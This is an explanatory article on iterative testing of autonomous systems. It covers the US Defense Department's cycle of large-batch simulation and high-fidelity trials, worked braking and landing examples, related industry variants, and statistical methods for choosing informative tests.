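# Iterative testing of autonomous systems: cycles of testing, analysis and redesign

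## Why one validation at the end is not enough

In iterative testing, engineers test a machine, study the results, correct the machine or the tests, and test again. Builders of autonomous systems, such as driverless vehicles and uncrewed aircraft, have adopted this practice because a single large examination of the finished product leaves too much undiscovered. That older practice still has strengths, and iterative testing keeps parts of it.

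### What makes a system autonomous

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats autonomy as delegation, in which people hand a task to a machine that carries it out without outside control. For example, a driverless cargo vehicle on ordinary roads has to stay on the roadway, avoid potholes and pedestrians, obey right of way and school-zone limits, respond to sirens, cope with closed roads and monitor its own fuel while delivering its load. Cruise control only holds a speed while a driver does everything else. The cargo vehicle may also be autonomous only part of the time. When it detects a construction crew, it might pull over and signal a remote operator, who steers it through the one-lane stretch and then returns it to autonomous driving. Testers then have to examine the handovers as well as the driving.

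Autonomy and artificial intelligence are different concepts. A vehicle may detect pedestrians with a vision program trained on example images and choose its route with hand-written rules, and it could in principle run on rules alone. Practitioners disagree about whether a vehicle that runs only on rules is autonomous. In *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems*, Song, Engström and Runeson (2021) reviewed 45 papers, held a focus group and interviewed engineers, and found no universal definition. Some interviewees thought that a system must change its own behaviour through learning to count as autonomous, while others accepted fixed rules as long as the system handled situations without help.

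The lack of a human operator matters more to a tester than the label "autonomous". A human driver notices fog, slows down and makes up for weaknesses in the car. Without a driver, the machine has to notice the fog, so someone has to test whether it does.

### The vocabulary of testing

Testing means running a system to collect data, and evaluation means judging from the data whether the system is good enough for its purpose. Evaluation can include verification, which is judging whether the system meets its written specification. It can also include validation, which is judging whether the system meets the need that the specification was supposed to capture, under conditions as realistic as possible.

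Suppose a specification requires the cargo vehicle to brake for any object taller than 30 centimetres. Engineers verify the vehicle by showing that it does. Validation is harder, because a vehicle that meets the specification could still run over a sleeping dog less than 30 centimetres high or brake for a drifting plastic bag that is taller.

Developmental testing guides engineers while they build a system. The test team plans and controls the conditions, often on a closed track. In operational testing, the intended users work with the system under realistic conditions, such as a training exercise for a military system. Both kinds must account for the operating conditions, meaning the range of places, weather, traffic, missions and other circumstances in which the system is supposed to work.

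### Development in stages

The best-known staged scheme is the waterfall model, in which a project moves from requirements to analysis, design, coding, testing and use, finishing each stage before starting the next. The V-shaped model arranges this sequence in two arms that meet at the bottom. Going down the left arm, engineers break the need into system requirements, then a design, then specifications for single components, which they build at the bottom. Going up the right arm, they test the components, then assemblies, then the whole system, and finally validate it against the original need. At each level on the right, they test against the document at the same height on the left.

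This arrangement lets an engineer trace a failed test back to the requirement behind it and spot requirements that no test covers. Testers who had no part in the design can use the documents to check the builders' work independently. At the end, an official can approve or reject a fixed product based on a complete file of evidence. This is a sensible way to develop a landing gear or a fuel pump, which has stable requirements and well-understood physics. The Department of Defense keeps a broadly linear sequence, from mission requirements to use in the field, around its own repeated test cycle.

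In linear validation, a system is developed in fixed stages and validated once, near the end, when it is finished. Engineers recognised the weakness of this approach early. Many accounts trace the waterfall model to *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems* (1970) by Winston Royce, who had worked on software for spacecraft missions. Royce drew the stages as a sequence of boxes and considered the underlying approach fundamentally sound, but wrote that the sequence was "risky and invites failure". Engineers could not observe a program's timing, storage and data transfer until the testing stage, and could only analyse them imprecisely beforehand.

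Royce therefore proposed to keep the stages and add to them. Program design should begin earlier, documentation should be thorough, specialists who had not designed the program should do much of the testing, and the customer should commit at several points before delivery. For a new kind of program, Royce advised developers to "do it twice". A 30-month project might spend 10 months on a pilot version, going through the whole process on a smaller scale, so that the version delivered to the customer was the second. One pilot is far less than a continuing cycle, but both are useful because some facts about a system can be learned only by running it.

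### Too many situations

Autonomy makes the old weakness much worse, starting with the number of things to test. Take ten factors that could affect the cargo vehicle: light, precipitation, road surface, road layout, traffic density, speed, type of obstacle, distance to the obstacle, weight of the load and cleanliness of the sensors. Give each factor only five levels, so that light runs from noon sun to an unlit night. The number of combinations is

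5¹⁰ = 9,765,625.

A single vehicle running continuously, at one minute per test, would need about eighteen and a half years to try each combination once. Thirteen factors give 1.2 billion combinations, and eighteen give 3.8 trillion. The Department of Defense likewise estimates that an autonomous system may meet billions to trillions of conditions and scenarios, and its list of weather factors alone is about as long as the whole list above.

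None of this includes timing or sequence. A run in which a pedestrian steps out one second later is a different test. If the ten factors can change just once during a run, from any combination to any other, the number of possible runs rises to about 95 trillion.

The count can overstate or understate the number of tests needed. Many combinations cannot occur, many others make no difference to the vehicle, and a well-chosen sample can represent a great many more. But five levels are coarse, and a failure may occur at a value between two of them. The list of factors is also incomplete, which is harder to fix. Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019), in *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, argue that nobody can fully describe a public road, because the possible interactions are unlimited and new ones appear after a product's release. They add that the relevant factors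 depend on the design, since a metal structure at the roadside matters to a vehicle with radar and may not matter to one without it.

Older rules for deciding when testing is complete do not make a single final validation sufficient either. Royce wanted testers to exercise every logic path in a program at least once, though he admitted that some people thought this nearly impossible. The rule is much less useful for a learned vision program, since much the same arithmetic may run whether the camera faces a child or an empty street. As the Department of Defense points out, running every line of code does not necessarily show that testers have examined the whole system adequately. A team also cannot drive until it happens to encounter the missing cases, because that would take more miles than it could feasibly cover.

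Every validation covers only a sample of the situations an autonomous system could face. A team that validates once has to choose that sample based on the problems it already suspects, and it can't use the results to choose better tests.

### Requirements that testing shows to be wrong

A final validation also assumes that the requirements are right. The Department of Defense describes engineers trying to specify that a robot arm should avoid objects while picking up a tool. The arm must not touch objects, but it must grasp the tool, which is an object. The engineers may instead list the objects to avoid, but then something not on the list may enter the workspace. Or they may remove the difficult behaviour from the requirements as untestable, which leaves the designer with little more than a general aim. People leave a great deal unsaid when they write instructions for other people, who can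 fill in the gaps, but a machine's designers and testers need all of it in writing.

Poddey and colleagues distinguish what people expect of a system from what they have managed to state. People may well be able to say what the vehicle should do in a particular scene, but they cannot list every relevant scene in advance. Each step from expectation to requirement to specification to code also rests on assumptions, some of them unnoticed. If an assumption is false, the vehicle can meet its specification exactly and still be dangerous. Unlike a random part failure, this danger will recur whenever the same circumstances do.

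Careful specification helps, but some requirements are still discovered late. Spacecraft engineers specify their software with great care, yet *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) reports that knowledge about requirements in such systems keeps emerging into deployment and beyond. *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, by the same researchers, examines anomaly reports from testing and operations. Many of the anomalies involved either a new requirement or new knowledge about an existing one. Testing such systems is therefore partly a way of finding out what the requirements should have been, which is useful during development. But when a test fails in a final validation, the fault may lie in the product or in the requirements document, and there is no time left to determine which.

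### Faults found when they cost most to fix

By the last stage of a project, other decisions depend on each mistake. Royce distinguished errors that a small code change would fix from failures of timing or storage that force a major redesign. Such a redesign could send a project back to its beginning and overrun its schedule or budget by up to 100 percent, though that figure is one manager's estimate from experience, not a survey result. Suppose the cargo vehicle's final trials show that its cameras recognise pedestrians too late at night. A new camera changes the images, so the vision program needs new training data. The program then takes longer to process each image, which leaves less time for braking, so the speed limits in the route planner are no longer valid. If engineers had found the fault in the first month, they would have chosen another camera before building the rest of the system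 around it.

Many failures in autonomous systems arise from interactions between components. A delay or a little noise in a sensor can disrupt every later step, from interpreting the scene to choosing an action, even when each component has passed its own tests. To find the cause, engineers need records of what the software perceived and why it chose as it did. They have to design the system to keep these records, which is one reason the Department of Defense wants testers involved while the requirements are still being written.

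### Software that changes after approval

An approval covers the version of the system that the testers examined. According to the Department of Defense, traditional military purchasing is based on the assumption that a system stays the same after deployment and needs no further testing. That assumption soon fails for software updated weekly or even daily, which is part of the department's case for continuous testing. Its directive on autonomous weapons already requires repeated verification, validation and testing for changes made after initial operational testing, to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. Some changes to how a weapon moves between operating states may require new operational testing of the whole system.

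A few systems may keep learning while in use, though this is not yet widespread. Test results for such a system describe only how it behaved when it was tested. The department gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. The change might be barely perceptible, and it might also keep the vehicle off brown ground it could drive on.

A system's surroundings can also change while its software stays the same. A ground vehicle built for fully marked American roads may be used in the United Kingdom, where traffic drives on the left, or on a road with no markings. Poddey and colleagues conclude that nobody can validate such systems "once for all time".

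### Where testers run their tests

Repeated testing is affordable only if most of the tests are cheap. Testers can choose among environments that differ in how much of the system and its surroundings is real.

| Environment | What is real | What is simulated | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation | Often the autonomous software itself | The vehicle, its sensors and the world | Trying very many situations, faster than real time |
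| Processor in the loop | The software on the type of computer that the vehicle carries | The rest of the vehicle and the world | Checking that decisions arrive in time |
| Hardware in the loop | The computer plus physical parts such as sensors or brakes | The remaining parts and the world | Finding faults in connections, signals and physical response |
| Mixed live and simulated test | The vehicle, and sometimes its operators | Some of the traffic, targets or threats | Dangerous or crowded encounters |
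| Live trial | The vehicle and its physical surroundings | Little or nothing | Confirming behaviour on a track, then in realistic use |

Methods further down the table are generally more accurate but allow fewer tests. The Department of Defense calls this a trade between completeness and accuracy, explaining that a method can examine a huge variety of circumstances only by making simplifying assumptions. For example, a simulation may run quickly because its radar model leaves out reflections from a wet guardrail. If those reflections make the real vehicle brake unnecessarily, even a million simulated runs will not reveal the problem. A live trial on a wet road includes the reflections even if nobody thought of them. Processor-in-the-loop tests are slower because they measure timing and so must run in real time. A team that wants to run more of them needs more computers.

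A live trial accurately shows how a system performs, but only in the conditions the trial includes. A trial on a closed track in fair weather, with a dummy as the pedestrian, covers a narrow range of the system's operating conditions.

Testers therefore use two broad kinds of test. Large-batch testing runs very many cheap, automated tests, usually in simplified simulation. High-fidelity testing runs a few costly tests that closely reproduce the real system and its surroundings, up to and including live trials. A thousand parallel simulations, each taking a minute, would cover the 9,765,625 combinations in just under seven days, whereas covering them with twenty live trials a day would take more than 1,300 years.

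## The test cycle, step by step

A team can use cheap mass tests to decide where to run expensive, accurate ones, then use the accurate results to check the cheap ones. The Department of Defense's Iterative Test Process Concept makes this a repeating procedure. The team runs a large batch of simulated tests on a small part of the system, studies the results and picks the most informative conditions. It then runs high-fidelity tests under those conditions and compares the two sets of results. If they disagree, the team corrects the simulation and repeats the batch. If they agree, it widens the scope and starts again.

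The department's guidebook does not assign these jobs to particular people, so the last column below names whoever would most naturally need each result.

| Step | What goes in | What the team does | What comes out | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-batch tests | A few components, a simulation and a list of conditions | Runs the components through every condition many times | A result and a recording for each run | Analysts |
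| Analysis | The batch results | Groups the conditions by how often the components succeed | A map of the components' limits | Test planners and designers |
| Selection | The map and the budget for accurate tests | Drops conditions with a predictable outcome | A short list of conditions | The crew at the track or laboratory |
| High-fidelity tests | The short list and real equipment | Reproduces each condition as accurately as possible | A small set of accurate results | Analysts and simulation engineers |
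| Comparison | Both sets of results for the same conditions | Checks whether they match | Agreement or a specific mismatch | The head of the test team |
| Repair, after a mismatch | The mismatch and the recordings | Corrects the simulation and repeats the batch | A corrected map | Test planners and designers |
| Wider scope, after agreement | The confirmed map | Adds components or operating conditions | A new subject and a new list of conditions | The whole team, in the next cycle |

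### One cycle for a vehicle that must stop

Suppose a team wants to know whether the driverless cargo vehicle will stop for obstacles. It starts with two components, the program that detects obstacles and the program that orders emergency braking. The list of conditions has five speeds, five levels of light, four kinds of obstacle, ten distances at which the obstacle comes into view, and a road that is either dry or wet. That makes

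5 × 5 × 4 × 10 × 2 = 2,000 conditions.

The team simulates each condition 50 times, with small random changes in sensor noise and in the obstacle's exact position, for a total of 100,000 runs. Each run takes a minute, so with 1,000 running in parallel, the full set finishes in 100 minutes.

In *A Holistic Look at Testing Autonomous Systems*, Scheidt (2016) gave the rule that a simulation must be at least as detailed as the picture of the world that the vehicle's reasoning software uses. Reasoning software usually works with abstractions such as "stationary obstacle, 30 metres ahead", so Scheidt concluded that simple simulators suit it. The same rule is much more demanding for the detection program in this example, because that program takes in camera images and the simulator has to produce convincing ones.

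Methods other than simulation can also cover many cases cheaply. The Department of Defense includes among them automated tools that search a program's source code for inputs that lead to unacceptable decisions and, where possible, mathematical analysis of the underlying algorithms.

The analysts now sort the conditions, each of which was run 50 times. In 1,840 conditions, the vehicle stopped in time in at least 48 runs. In 100, it did so at most twice. The remaining 60 lie in between and form the performance boundary, the set of conditions where a system goes from mostly succeeding to mostly failing. Here the boundary is roughly where the obstacle comes into view at the vehicle's stopping distance.

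Designers should examine the 100 failing conditions straight away, though some may be impossible for any vehicle to handle, such as a crate falling off a truck five metres ahead. They should also examine the failures within the large successful group. Each condition in that group is allowed up to two failures, so the group could contain as many as 3,680 failed runs, which is a lot if the obstacle is a pedestrian.

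The budget allows 60 runs on a track. If the team drew them at random from the 100,000, it could expect about 55 in the easy conditions, three in the failing ones and two in between, with a one-in-six chance of none in between. The department advises against this, because a test with a known outcome produces little useful evidence. A simple measure of a single run's uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the vehicle stops. This is 0.25 when the vehicle stops half the time and 0.0099 when it stops 99 times in 100, about one twenty-fifth as much.

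That reasoning assumes the simulated probabilities are correct, which the track runs are partly meant to check. So the team puts 48 runs near the boundary and keeps eight for easy conditions and four for failing ones. The trial uses soft dummies as obstacles and takes three days at twenty runs a day.

As predicted, the vehicle stops in all eight runs under the easy conditions and in none under the failing conditions. The 48 boundary runs are split evenly between dry and wet road, and the simulation predicts about 12 stops on each. The vehicle stops 13 times on the dry road but only four times on the wet road. If each wet run had an even chance of a stop, four or fewer stops would occur in about one in 1,300 sets of 24 runs.

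According to the department, a mismatch like this usually means a flaw in the models or assumptions behind the batch tests. The recordings show that the vehicle noticed the obstacles as early as in the simulation, but then slid further. Its stopping distance d is

d = vt + v²/(2μg),

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act, μ the friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second with a delay of half a second, the simulation used a wet-road friction of 0.6 and got a distance of 13.5 metres. A separate skid test on the track gives a friction of 0.4, and so 17.7 metres.

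The engineers correct the simulation's friction error, which the boundary runs exposed, and repeat the 50,000 wet runs. They also repeat a sample of the dry runs as a regression test, which checks that what worked before the change still works. In the corrected results, 89,500 runs lie in conditions that the vehicle nearly always passes, 6,900 in conditions where it nearly always fails, and 3,600 in between. Fifty conditions that had looked easy no longer do. Eight track runs spread at random over the 1,840 easy conditions would have had only about a one-in-five chance of hitting any of those fifty.

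### The test loop and the redesign loop

At the end of this cycle the team has a better simulation and a more accurate map, but the vehicle has not changed and still slides into obstacles on wet roads. The Department of Defense describes the cycle in the same way. When accurate results contradict the batch, testers find and repair the flaws in their models, then correct the batch results. The department includes no step for repairing the system. Testers can widen the scope once the two kinds of test agree, even if the vehicle performs badly in both.

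This fits the guidebook's main readers, independent government test teams, who can correct their own simulations but usually don't write the vehicle's software. The department lists better system performance among the benefits of its overall process, so it clearly expects somebody to fix the faults.

The test loop is the cycle of improving the tests and simulation models while the system stays the same. The redesign loop is the cycle of changing the system in response to test results. Correcting the friction value is part of the test loop, while making the vehicle drive more slowly in the rain is part of the redesign loop.

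Designers depend on the test loop to identify faults correctly. If the simulated road had been too slippery instead of too grippy, they might have slowed down a vehicle that was stopping well. Each redesign also invalidates some of the testers' earlier results. The *White paper* (2026), on transferring civilian research to defence, lists updates, retraining, reconfiguration and sensor replacement as changes that each require new evidence. The corrected simulation stays valid for longer than the results because new software does not change how slippery a wet road is.

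A team that changes the simulation and the vehicle at the same time can misread its own progress. Suppose the designers add the rule about rain while the simulation engineers correct the friction. Before the changes, 92,000 runs were in conditions that the vehicle nearly always passed. After them, the number is 93,400, an apparent gain of 1,400. But the old vehicle scores 89,500 in the corrected simulation, so the redesign gained 3,900, and the stricter test offset most of that gain. To see this, the team has to run the old vehicle in the new simulation before it switches to the new vehicle.

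### From one component to a team of vehicles

The Department of Defense recommends testing isolated AI components first, such as a target detector and the camera that feeds it. Later cycles test assemblies, such as all the programs a vehicle uses to perceive its surroundings. Testing then moves on to the whole platform and teams of platforms.

Each time the team tests more of the system at once, it can examine problems that the smaller tests could not reveal. Once the team combines the cargo vehicle's camera with its laser scanner, the camera may place a crate at 30 metres and the scanner at 34, and another program must determine whether there are one or two crates. With the whole vehicle, the team can test what happens when the brakes are hot from a long descent under a full load. In a convoy, a vehicle that steers around a crate may leave too little room for the vehicle behind it to do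 the same, even though both handle the crate well when alone.

Starting with few factors keeps the number of test runs manageable. If the team adds five more factors with five levels each, its 2,000 conditions become 6.25 million, and running each one 50 times on the same computers would take about 217 days. The department therefore wants testers to derive the conditions for each stage from the cycles before it. If the team combines the new factors with only the 72 conditions that the corrected simulation placed near the boundary, the work takes about eight days. This shortcut can miss failures, because a heavy load lengthens the stopping distance and may turn a condition that was easy with an empty vehicle into a failure. Some of the new batch should therefore come from conditions away from the old boundary.

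The kind of test that is accurate enough also depends on the scope. For the braking programs, a bench with the real onboard computer and brakes might be enough. To study how people work with the system, testers can connect that kind of real-time rig to operator simulators. For a convoy or a group of aircraft, they can mix live vehicles with simulated ones and later join a military exercise.

Between cycles, a team may add components, operating conditions or both. Adding one thing at a time makes the next mismatch easier to trace but takes more cycles. The department warns that integration tests are necessary but cannot reveal everything that components or vehicles will do together, because some unintended effects arise only in complex real-world environments. The cycles continue until the team has examined the entire system under "sufficiently robust" conditions. The department does not quantify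 this standard, so each programme has to decide what is sufficient.

### The linear process around the cycle

The Department of Defense places this cycle inside a larger, more linear process that begins with the mission. Engineers derive formal requirements for the autonomy from the mission. These requirements specify which decisions the platform must make, what information it needs to make them, how to judge those decisions, and under which operating conditions the requirements apply.

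Suppose the cargo vehicle's mission is to supply a remote camp by night over unpaved roads. One of its decisions is whether to stop for an object, drive around it or call a remote operator. For this decision, the vehicle needs data on the object's position, its own speed and the road surface. A good decision might keep the vehicle at least two metres from the object without stopping the convoy unnecessarily for shadows. Testers need these details before the first batch, because the details determine which conditions go on the list and what counts as a pass.

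Engineers can do some analysis before the software exists by putting a simple numerical description of the planned AI into a model of the whole system and calculating what the AI would be worth. For example, the stopping formula above, with a friction of 0.4 and a delay of half a second, gives a maximum speed on a wet road of about 57 kilometres an hour for a detector with a range of 40 metres, and about 71 for a range of 60 metres. The team can then decide whether the extra speed justifies a more expensive sensor.

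At the end of the process, the test team combines its results into an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe and fit for a stated use. An official uses this case to decide whether to certify the system. The department accepts weaker evidence about the autonomous software if the platform also has validated runtime assurance, an onboard monitor that steps in when the software is about to do something unsafe. Once the system is in use, the monitor and checks between missions have to confirm that conditions are still within the range for which the models are valid.

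In describing this process, the department says much more about deriving tests from requirements than about revising requirements based on test results. As the previous section described, spacecraft engineers learned many of their requirements from anomalies in testing and operation. A project that never revises its first requirements would repeat any mistake in them in every cycle.

### How the Pentagon arrived at the cycle

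The main ideas are about a decade older than the guidebook. In 2014 a working group from across the US armed services and their laboratories began to coordinate research on testing autonomy. Its plan, the Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015), argued that the less checking a project had done during early design, the harder testing became. The group also complained about the cost of late redesign and said that later teams often could not reuse test evidence.

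One of the group's five goals was to build "cumulative evidence" through a progressive sequence of modelling, simulation and testing. Researchers would record results in standard formats, leaving fewer factors to examine in the final operational tests. The group also redrew the V-shaped model to include verification during and between all the main development activities. Most testing would take place before anyone assembled the complete system at a test range, and the final trials would confirm existing evidence. The group conceded that nobody yet had effective methods for recording, combining and reusing the results.

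Scheidt, of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, addressed the strategy's five goals at a testing conference in March 2016. Scheidt arranged the available methods in a sequence borrowed from research on uncrewed aircraft: mathematical proof, tests of the code, simulation, hardware tests and flight. Simulation's role, as in today's cycle, was to identify the "boundary" tests of greatest value for the later methods.

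This was based partly on practice. In early 2014 the laboratory's team had flown a small hand-launched aircraft in five test events at the Army's Aberdeen Test Center, using software that could surround it with real and simulated participants. Scheidt said it was still an unsolved problem to combine field experience, controlled experiments and mathematical proofs into one argument.

The Pentagon's test office sponsored workshops on the subject in 2015, 2019 and 2022, the first to identify the difficulties and the others to collect lessons and good practice. This history comes from *Autonomous Systems*, a web page published under the Pentagon's newer name, the Department of War. The page also gives 2024 as the planned date for the guidebook, which appeared in September 2025. The guidebook refers readers to Scheidt's talk for more on the overall process, recommends "maximum value" test conditions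 in nearly the same words as the talk, and adds instructions for what to do when accurate tests contradict the simulation. The procedure therefore rests mainly on testers' pooled experience, and much less on measured comparisons with projects that didn't use it.

### Versions that change the system

Poddey and colleagues, who work at the engineering company Bosch, put redesign inside the cycle. Their procedure begins with a product idea, before there is anything to run. At every level of the design, from the general concept down to single components, the developers describe the product, its purpose and its surroundings. They add the constraints that should prevent unacceptable losses, the assumptions behind the description, and monitors that would reveal a broken assumption or constraint. They also plan how the product should recover or shut down safely, and collect evidence that has to meet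 stated quality criteria. The work then proceeds as follows:

1. The developers list every new assumption that came up while they were writing the description.
2. They check each part of the description against each new assumption and change whatever conflicts with it.
3. If these changes bring in further assumptions, they list those and check again. The description is consistent once a full pass adds nothing new.
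4. If the evidence also meets the criteria, they work out the next, more detailed level of the design.
5. If they cannot reach a valid result, they look for another design at the same level. If that fails too, they go up one level at a time until they find one that works.

For example, the cargo vehicle's designers might assume that it can tell when fog has cut visibility below 40 metres. To check this, they add a monitor that measures how clearly the camera sees the painted lane lines. This adds the assumption that the road has lane lines, which is false for the unpaved roads in the mission. The designers replace the monitor with a separate visibility sensor, which works only while its lens is clean, so the vehicle also needs a way to detect dirt. The designers make these changes before the first batch of tests. When a solution fails at one level, each step up to a more general level leaves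 some of the validation work below it unused. Poddey and colleagues therefore prefer to find an alternative as close as possible to the level that failed.

Their work also exposes a weakness in using a simulation to choose the track tests. If developers base the design and a test on the same mistaken assumptions, the system may pass and the assumptions will appear to be confirmed. A simulation that leaves out reflections from wet guardrails will not identify wet guardrails as an informative condition, so the track crew may never test them. Poddey and colleagues keep their monitors separate from the model, and leave them running after release, to catch such errors.

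In April 2025, the British defence company QinetiQ described a variant of the test cycle for software agents that defend military computer networks without a human operator. It developed the process as a blueprint for Dstl, the UK government's defence research laboratory. The process has six phases, with repeated cycles of evaluation and refinement, and the testers keep updating a list of the main risks. Other companies trained the agents, and QinetiQ evaluated them independently.

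The evaluators first compared the agents in a simulated military network called PrimAITE, then moved the best one to a more realistic environment called PalisAIDE. They used the less realistic environment to choose between candidate systems, whereas the Pentagon's cycle uses one to choose the conditions for testing a single system. The networks contained two types of automated attacker and a range of users with missions to complete. QinetiQ scored each agent by how well those missions went, using a network with no attacks and no defence as the baseline. It also measured how well the agent restored the network after an attack, and whether it did any harm when there was no attack. The last measurement matters because an agent could stop every intruder by disconnecting everyone, including legitimate users.

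Moving to the second environment revealed differences in how the two had been configured, which would be dealt with in the test loop. It also suggested that more varied training would make the agents more robust, and changing the training would be a redesign. QinetiQ proposed this for future work, and said that the agents needed further development and acceptance rules before deployment.

*Project Zeus*, a demonstration at the Radnor military range in Wales in October 2023, also paired synthetic and live tests. Companies working with the UK Ministry of Defence generated evidence on a layered synthetic copy of the range and validated it in live trials.

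### What the cycle costs

The Department of Defense acknowledges three difficulties with the process. It is complex and requires considerable expertise. It takes a lot of time, staff and equipment, including some equipment that traditional test ranges don't own. It also produces large amounts of data that must be managed and analysed.

Storing the data can be a serious problem. If each of the cargo vehicle's 100,000 simulated runs saves 200 megabytes of images and records, one batch fills 20 terabytes. Keeping only the 8,000 runs from the failing and boundary conditions would cut this to 1.6 terabytes, but the team would have no recordings from the fifty conditions that wrongly looked easy. It could instead save the settings and random numbers behind each run and recreate the run when needed. That works only if the simulation gives the same result every time and the team keeps the old versions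 of both the simulator and the vehicle's software. The department advises testers to plan how they will reduce, analyse and report their data before they begin.

The department concedes that its process may look too complex and cumbersome compared with traditional testing. It argues that refining the models in early cycles removes unnecessary tests of the full system later, and that the savings from fewer late fixes and failures are likely to greatly exceed the costs. It gives no figures for this. The balance will differ between programmes, because a family of vehicles built on common software can share one set of simulators and test tools, while a programme with one simple vehicle has to pay for its own. The department hopes to provide a shared set as a joint digital range. It expects testers to adapt the process to the system, since some systems have a single AI component and others have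 dozens that depend on one another.

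## Choosing what to test next

Teams use the results of one batch of tests to choose the next. The choice matters most for live trials, which are scarce, but it also matters when simulating one mission takes hours. Testers can run designed experiments in sequence, search for the performance boundary, or search directly for failures. Each approach relies on some notion of how informative a test will be.

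### How much a test can teach

As the choice of track runs showed, a test with a predictable result teaches little. Entropy measures how uncertain a result is before anyone sees it. For a test that fails with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A test with a failure probability of 0.5 is as uncertain as a fair coin toss, so it has an entropy of 1 bit. A test with a failure probability of 0.01 has an entropy of about 0.08 bits. But entropy is the same whether a failure would scratch the paint or kill someone, so the team has to judge severity separately.

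A test's result may also be uncertain purely because of chance. Suppose a small uncrewed aircraft has to land in gusty wind. In one condition it has failed 500 of 1,000 landings, because success depends on when a gust arrives. In another condition nobody has tried a landing, and the engineers think it equally likely that the software always copes or never does. The result of the next landing has an entropy of 1 bit in either condition. But a landing in the untried condition would show whether the software copes there, while another in the familiar condition would tell the engineers almost nothing new.

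Expected information gain captures this difference. It is the average amount by which a test result will reduce the team's uncertainty about the system. If θ is the unknown probability of failure in a given condition, then

expected gain = H(average of θ) − average of H(θ).

Both averages are taken over the values of θ that the team considers possible, weighted by how likely the team thinks each one is. The first term is the total uncertainty about the result. The second is the part due to chance, which would remain even if the team knew θ exactly. For the untried condition, θ is either 0 or 1, so the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. After 1,000 landings with 500 failures, the gain from another landing is less than a thousandth of a bit. If the team thinks θ is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal odds, the gain is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits.

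Testing one condition also gives the team information about similar conditions. Bryan, Schneider and colleagues point out in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries* that calculating the gain over every possible condition would identify the best single next experiment, but this is intractable for continuous, nonlinear problems. Testers therefore use simpler rules that approximate this calculation.

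### Designed experiments in sequence

In a designed experiment, testers choose combinations of factors so that a small number of runs shows the factors' separate and combined effects. The Department of Defense requires its testers to use such statistical techniques. It also recommends sequential testing, in which each set of runs builds on earlier results.

Using earlier results to choose the next test can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose wind speed is the only factor, and an aircraft always lands safely up to some speed and always fails above it. Locating that limit to within a thousandth of the range would take about 1,000 evenly spaced tests. A team that tests the midpoint, discards the half whose results it can now infer, and repeats would need only ten.

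*Adaptive Grid Designs for Classifying Monotonic Binary Deterministic Computer Simulations* (2025) extends this idea to several factors. It applies to simulations that always give the same result for the same inputs, and in which raising a factor can only change the result in one direction. Testers run the simulation at the corners of a grid, then on finer and finer grids, skipping any point whose result they can infer.

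In a simple example, an aircraft is tested at nine levels of wind and nine of load, each numbered from 0 to 8, which gives 81 combinations. It lands whenever the two numbers add up to nine or less. The testers start with the four corners. The next grid adds five points, but they need to run only three. For example, the aircraft has already landed with the heaviest load in no wind, so it must also land with half that load. The next two grids add 16 and 56 points, of which the testers need to run 7 and 15. They have then classified all 81 combinations with 29 runs. With a design fixed in advance, the error can shrink no faster than n^(−1/p) for n runs and p factors, so halving it with three factors takes at least eight times as many runs.

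Changing one factor at a time can mislead testers if a factor helps under some conditions and harms under others. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tested software that spins a reversing car through 180 degrees. The software did best when it began the spin at 10 metres per second, and it almost never succeeded at 14 or more. At 6 metres per second, it succeeded only with the earliest of three settings for when to stop turning, although a later setting improved its results at 10.

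Chandra Shekar and colleagues designed a search that allows for such interactions. Their simulated grid had six factors and 1,152 conditions. They ran all of them to establish the correct answers, then replayed the search on the recorded results:

1. The search tests the corners of the grid in each kind of weather, which took 128 runs.
2. Where two points on a line give different results, it tests the point halfway between them and repeats until the change lies between neighbouring levels. This took 60 runs.
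3. It tests 32 points in the middle of the grid, in case the corners give a false picture of the interior.
4. It tests every neighbour of each success until it has surrounded all the successes it knows of, which took 411 runs. It repeats the halving and the tracing until they add nothing new.

The search used 631 runs, or 55 percent of the grid, and found 181 of the 195 successful conditions. The same number of random runs would have found about 107. The 14 missed successes were in two small, isolated groups. Missing them does not reduce safety, because the search reports a condition as successful only after running it.

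Chandra Shekar and colleagues could have saved more runs by dropping two factors, which they had included to check their test set-up. The success rate was almost the same by day and by night, and it hardly changed with how long the simulation ran after the manoeuvre. Holding both factors constant after a few early runs would have left 192 conditions, less than a third of the number of runs the search used.

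### Searching for the boundary with a surrogate

With twenty factors, even the corners of a grid number more than a million, too many to test. Testers can instead fit a surrogate, a fast statistical approximation of the simulation, to the runs they have completed. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which predicts the result for any untested condition, with a margin of error that grows with distance from the tested ones. The predicted result is usually a continuous score, such as the aircraft's distance from an obstacle in metres.

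Bryan and colleagues proposed a rule called the straddle for choosing the next test. It selects the condition x that maximises

1.96σ(x) − |μ(x) − h|.

x is a full description of one condition, such as a particular wind, load and obstacle position. μ(x) is the surrogate's predicted score for that condition, and σ(x) is the standard deviation of the prediction, which measures its uncertainty. The threshold h separates passing scores from failing ones, so |μ(x) − h| is the predicted score's distance from it. The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, in which 95 percent of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean.

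Suppose the aircraft must keep at least 2 metres from obstacles, so h = 2:

| Candidate condition | μ, metres | σ, metres | Straddle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold, with many tests nearby | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Fairly near the threshold, with few tests nearby | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.46 |
| Far from the threshold, with very few tests nearby | 9.0 | 1.5 | −4.06 |

The team would test the middle candidate. A negative score means the surrogate's 95 percent range lies entirely on one side of the threshold, so the team expects to learn little about the boundary there. After each test, the team refits the surrogate and scores new candidates, drawn at random to avoid the blind spots between the points of a fixed grid.

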